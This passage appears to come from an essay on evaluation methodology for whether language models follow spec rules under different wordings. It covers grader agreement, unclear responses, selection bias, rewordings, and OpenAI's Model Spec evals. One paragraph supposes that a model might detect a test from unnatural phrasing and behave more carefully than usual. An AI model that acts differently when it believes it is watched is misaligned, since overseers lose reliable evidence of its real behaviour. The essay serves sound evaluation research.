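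A better procedure gives graders an "unknown" option and hides which model and wording produced each response. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, two models labelled every free-text response separately, and a third settled their disagreements without seeing the earlier labels. The first two agreed on 99 percent of responses from the hosted commercial models but only 84 percent of those from the Qwen models, which ranged from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A test of a small fine-tuned model will therefore need more human checking than the 99 percent figure suggests.

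The tester must then decide what to do with unclear responses. Slocum and colleagues left them out, which can bias a comparison if one model gives more of them. On questions about recent events, their untrained model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned one about 20 percent of the time. Suppose a model keeps the courier rule in 70 of 100 calls, breaks it in 10 and gives an unclear response in 20. Leaving out the unclear responses gives a kept rate of 87.5 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, and reporting that range is more honest than choosing one figure.

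Leaving out models that fail an earlier test causes a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of an edit only when the model had accepted the edit, which suited their question. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns that its scores for different methods are based on between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits and are not directly comparable. If a tester runs the action test only on models that can recite the courier rule, the result will overstate how often training works.

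### Rewordings that change the task

Rewording a question can make it easier without changing its meaning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording only the correct option in multiple-choice tests raised scores by 5 to 9 points, though the models knew no more than before. The researchers therefore reworded all the options. In the courier test, the tester should reword the forbidden and permitted cases in the same way, so that the model can't use an odd phrase to tell which calls it should refuse.

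Comparing the model with one that has the rule in its prompt helps detect differences in difficulty, and swapping the trained and held-out forms helps cancel them. Neither method fully solves the problem that some phrasings sound unrealistic. No shop manager would say, "If you may name the courier to a caller, that caller has given the order number." A model given this instruction during a phone call might infer that it is being tested and respond more carefully than usual, which would hide a real gap. Contrapositives therefore belong in the recall and judgment tests, where odd wording distorts the results less. For the action test, people who haven't seen the results could rate how natural each version of the instructions sounds, and the tester could compare only versions with similar ratings.

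### Do developers report results by wording?

Developers have some of what they need to run such tests on their own specs. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. The conversations cover 225 clauses, and at least one researcher checked each conversation for realism and relevance. Compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent.

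OpenAI breaks these results down by model and by section of the spec, but not by wording. The set has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, far too few to measure a wording gap for any one rule. Guo and Wolfe describe it as a low-resolution view of the whole spec and say it covers everyday situations rather than adversarial prompts.

The grading is more careful than in many academic tests. Each conversation has a short guide to what counts as compliance. The researchers checked these guides by writing sample responses, having people label them, and confirming that the guides led to the same verdicts as the labels. GPT-5 Thinking then scores each real response five times from 1 to 7, and only a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Under this strict cutoff, a drop in the median from 6 to 5 after a rewording would count as a new violation, so a report that breaks down results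 by wording should include the scores as well as the verdicts.

Adding wordings to this set would take fairly little work. If OpenAI rewrote all 596 conversations in four more forms, such as negated and indirect ones, the set would have 2,980. With compliance near 87 percent, the margin of error for each form would be about 3 points, assuming the conversations are independent. The test could then detect a form that lowers compliance across rules, but not a gap in a single rule. Unlike the courier experiment, it couldn't separate trained wordings from held-out ones, because a finished model may have been trained on any of them.

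Other published tests vary something other than wording. Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as fairness and profit, but did not reword the same request. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds that some evidence about how well models follow their specs is public, but that there are significant gaps in that evidence. The public evidence includes the tests in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of whether the model respects its hierarchy of instructions.
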